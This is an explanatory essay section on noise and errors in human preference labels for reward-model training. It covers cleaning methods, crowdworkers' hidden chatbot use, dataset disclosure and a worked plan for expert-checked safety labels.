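A little algebra shows how much the judges matter. Suppose each pair has one right answer, raters are wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of pairs and the committee on a share $\delta$, and their errors are independent. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

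$$D = \varepsilon(1-\delta) + \delta(1-\varepsilon), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon = \frac{D-\delta}{1-2\delta}$$

| Committee's error rate | Raters' error rate on harmlessness (39% disagreement) | Raters' error rate on helpfulness (21% disagreement) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39% | 21% |
| 10% | 36% | 14% |
| 20% | 32% | 2% |

The helpfulness labels could be nearly perfect, or wrong a fifth of the time. If raters and judges share some mistakes, the true error rates could be higher than any in the table. Where both replies are equally bad, neither choice of label is wrong.

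Checking the same dataset against other standards gives different rates. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* reports estimates from Cleanlab, a program that flags a label when a trained classifier gives it a low probability. Anthropic's researchers agreed with crowdworkers on 63% of about 320 pairs.

| What counts as correct | Share of Anthropic's 2022 labels in conflict with it |
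|---|---|
| The unanimous view of eight reward models | 7% |
| The majority view of the same models | 26% |
| The choices of Anthropic's researchers | 37% |
| The predictions of a classifier, using Cleanlab | 39% |

The share of labels that Cleanlab flags measures how predictable the labels are. It would be very low for a dataset whose raters all followed a simple but mistaken rule, and very high for honest answers to questions that split people 60–40. Cleanlab flagged 48% of labels in SHP, which comes from people's votes on Reddit, but only 6% in UltraFeedback and 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset with labels from both people and AI. It also flagged only 3.6% in HelpSteer, which has human labels, so human labels do not always look noisy by this measure.

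*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compares people's preferences between attempts at a robotic task with the reward built into the simulation. On two datasets, people contradicted the reward 55% and 60% of the time, which the paper calls noise. But random labels would contradict it only about half the time, so careless mistakes can't explain the 60% rate unless the sample was small. People were probably judging something the reward didn't measure, such as how smooth the movement looked.

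### Automated cleaning

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 automated cleaning methods on four datasets, including Anthropic's. They trained Llama-3-8B on each cleaned version and scored its replies with the reward model that had scored HH-Clean. In 30 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset, the average score was lower than without cleaning.

The most dependable method was to remove every pair whose label conflicted with the rankings of a majority of six reward models. This raised the score on all four datasets, and flipping the labels instead did worse on each. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removal raised the average score from 6.3 to 8.5, while flipping lowered it to 3.2.

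Yeh and Li read 50 of the pairs that this method had flagged in HelpSteer2. Many began with a bare greeting or a vague request, so neither reply could be very good. Flipping the label can't fix such a pair. Some of the flagged labels were also correct.

Other results are harder to explain. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the labels that conflicted with *all* six models' judgements lowered the score to 3.3. Those labels should have been the most obvious errors, so some of the differences may be due to chance variation between training runs. The largest gain from removal was also on the dataset that Cleanlab rated cleanest, although Cleanlab checked harm-severity labels and Yeh and Li used preference labels.

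They acknowledge that, without correct labels for comparison, they can't tell how many errors a method finds or how many good labels it discards. For safety data, the discarded good labels matter most, because the most dependable method in the benchmark would delete a specialist's correct label whenever most of the reward models failed to detect the harm.

### People and AI checking together

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, put people back into the process. They gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and kept 26 million. The first stage had eight rounds and covered about a million pairs:

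1. People checked a small set of pairs, using written guidance for each one.
2. The team trained a reward model on pairs that AI models had checked, and tested it on the pairs that people had checked.
3. For each test pair, a program retrieved similar unchecked pairs. It took eight if the reward model had chosen wrongly, and fewer the more confident a correct choice was. At 55% confidence it took four, and at 95% only one.
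4. AI models labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-checked examples in their prompts.

The second stage used no people. It kept any label that matched the reward model's own preference and sent the others to AI models.

Tests on one round of the first stage suggest that the human work was worth paying for. Checking by AI models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. How people worked also mattered a great deal:

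| What the human checkers had | Average score |
|---|---|
| No checking | 71.0 |
| Only the conversation and the two replies | 71.4 |
| Also notes on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also the full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

Each method used a different set of pairs, and models trained on the unchecked sets differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from unaided checking may therefore not be real. Unaided checking is also the closest of the three methods to what raters did in 2022.

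Some of the benchmarks use mathematics or code with checkable answers, so this evidence is less circular than the HH-Clean result. The final 8-billion-parameter model also did better on a test of picking the least harmful of several replies, with 83% accuracy compared with 57% for its predecessor of the same size.

Liu and colleagues also raised the final average from 85.8 to 88.6 by flipping the labels their process had rejected and adding those pairs back. This contrasts with Yeh and Li's finding, perhaps because human-guided checking is better at telling a reversed label from an unusable pair. The weak point is the second stage, where a pair passes without human review if the original label and the reward model reflect the same misconception.

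### Raters who ask a chatbot

Skywork's checkers could consult AI assistants as long as they made the final decision themselves. Elsewhere, raters use AI without telling anyone. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-generated ones. The share was 60% among researchers with more than five years' experience, so less experienced researchers may have missed some.

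Two earlier studies cited in the paper give more direct estimates. One estimated that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers used AI to write text. In the other, 34% of participants on the platform Prolific said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions.

All these figures are about writing. The researchers in the survey mostly spotted AI use by the style of the text or by unusually fast work. A preference label records only which reply the rater chose, so there is no writing style to check. If a rater pastes both replies into a chatbot and copies its choice, the label may look the same as one the rater chose unaided.

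Copied answers would not stand out in agreement figures either. Suppose that each rating has a one-in-three chance of being copied from the same chatbot, and that two ratings agree 70% of the time unless both are copies. Overall agreement rises only to 73%. But with five ratings per item, at least three will be copies on 21% of items, and the chatbot's choice will become the majority label for those items. Even copying from different chatbots would make labels look more reliable. *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data, reports that AI raters agreed on over 90% of 300 samples, while people agreed on nearly 80%.

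*Whose Assessment of Distress?* told raters not to use AI, blocked known browser agents and flagged anyone who selected and copied text. In the survey, about two thirds of those who took precautions warned workers against AI, and about a third disabled copy and paste. Raters can still photograph the screen and give the image to a chatbot. A more direct test is to include items that popular chatbots are known to get wrong, then look more closely at raters who make the same unusual mistakes as one chatbot.

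If many raters are copying, using their labels to validate an AI judge becomes circular, because the judge may be compared with itself.

### What developers disclose

Public datasets increasingly include details about how their ratings were collected. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, reports 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers hired them through a labelling platform and told them to follow their own opinions rather than a rubric. The median rater completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249. Readers can tell from these details that the labels are opinions, and that no small group dominates them the way about 20 people dominated Anthropic's 2022 data.

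Low agreement figures are as informative as high ones. Zhang and colleagues report a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. Agreement this low matters to anyone who trains on the majority labels alone.

Companies disclose much less about the data behind their products. Lambert lists basic open questions, such as who the raters are, whether developers treat disagreement as noise or as information, and whether repetitive labelling changes people's preferences. Outsiders can read OpenAI's Model Spec, but they don't know how it translates into instructions for raters, so they can't check whether those instructions had the intended effect on a model's behaviour. The 2026 documents from Anthropic and OpenAI discussed earlier mention paid human work only in general terms.

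### A plan for 10,000 safety pairs

Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs of replies to sensitive requests and 50 trained raters. Raters see the replies in random order and can choose A, B, "both acceptable" or "both unsafe". The following plan requires 38% more ratings than labelling each pair once, plus the experts' time.

| Step | Pairs | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| One rating of every pair | 10,000 | 10,000 |
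| Two more raters on randomly chosen pairs | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| The same rater again, at least two weeks later, with the replies in reverse order | 500 | 500 |
| The same rater again, with the request reworded | 300 | 300 |
| Two experts, working separately | 800 | 1,600 |

The experts should see 400 pairs on which all three raters agreed, 200 on which they split, and every pair about the gravest harms, perhaps another 200. If two experts judge each pair, at five minutes per judgement, the work takes about 133 hours. Half of the expert labels should be kept for a final test and hidden from anyone who trains raters or tunes a cleaning method.

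The thresholds below are judgement calls, and the developer should fix them before seeing any results:

| Result | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| The two experts disagree on more than 20% of pairs | Stop. Settle the policy first, because there is no standard to check raters against |
| Raters repeat their own choice less than 80% of the time | Stop. Simplify the task or give raters more information |
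| Rewording changes answers at least 10 points more often than an exact repeat | Stop. Find out which phrases sway people |
| Raters agree with themselves at least 15 points more than with each other | Take no majority votes until somebody has collected and read raters' reasons |
| Experts reject more than 5% of unanimous labels | Stop. More raters would repeat the mistake |
| Experts reject any unanimous label on the gravest harms | Withhold that whole category |
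| Raters call both replies unsafe | Remove the pair from preference training and keep both replies as unsafe examples |

The 80% threshold is not especially strict. If nearly all answers are A or B, a rater who repeats a choice 80% of the time gives their usual answer about 89% of the time. With only ten exact repeats per rater, the developer can judge the consistency of the group but not of individual raters.

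Preference data can pass the expert check and still contain errors. If about 60% of pairs would get a unanimous label, the 400 checked pairs are a sample of about 6,000. Even if the experts reject none of the 400, the true error rate could be as high as 0.75%, or about 45 of the 6,000 pairs. The experts therefore check every pair about the gravest harms, not just a sample.

Suppose the experts reject 26 of the 400 unanimous labels, or 6.5%. Nineteen of these are from the 60 pairs about self-harm, mostly because raters preferred replies that presented ice cubes as a proven way to prevent self-harm. The other seven are from the remaining 340 pairs, a rejection rate of 2%. The developer should hold back all the self-harm pairs, explain the evidence on coping methods in the raters' instructions and collect those labels again. The other pairs can go into training if they pass the remaining checks.
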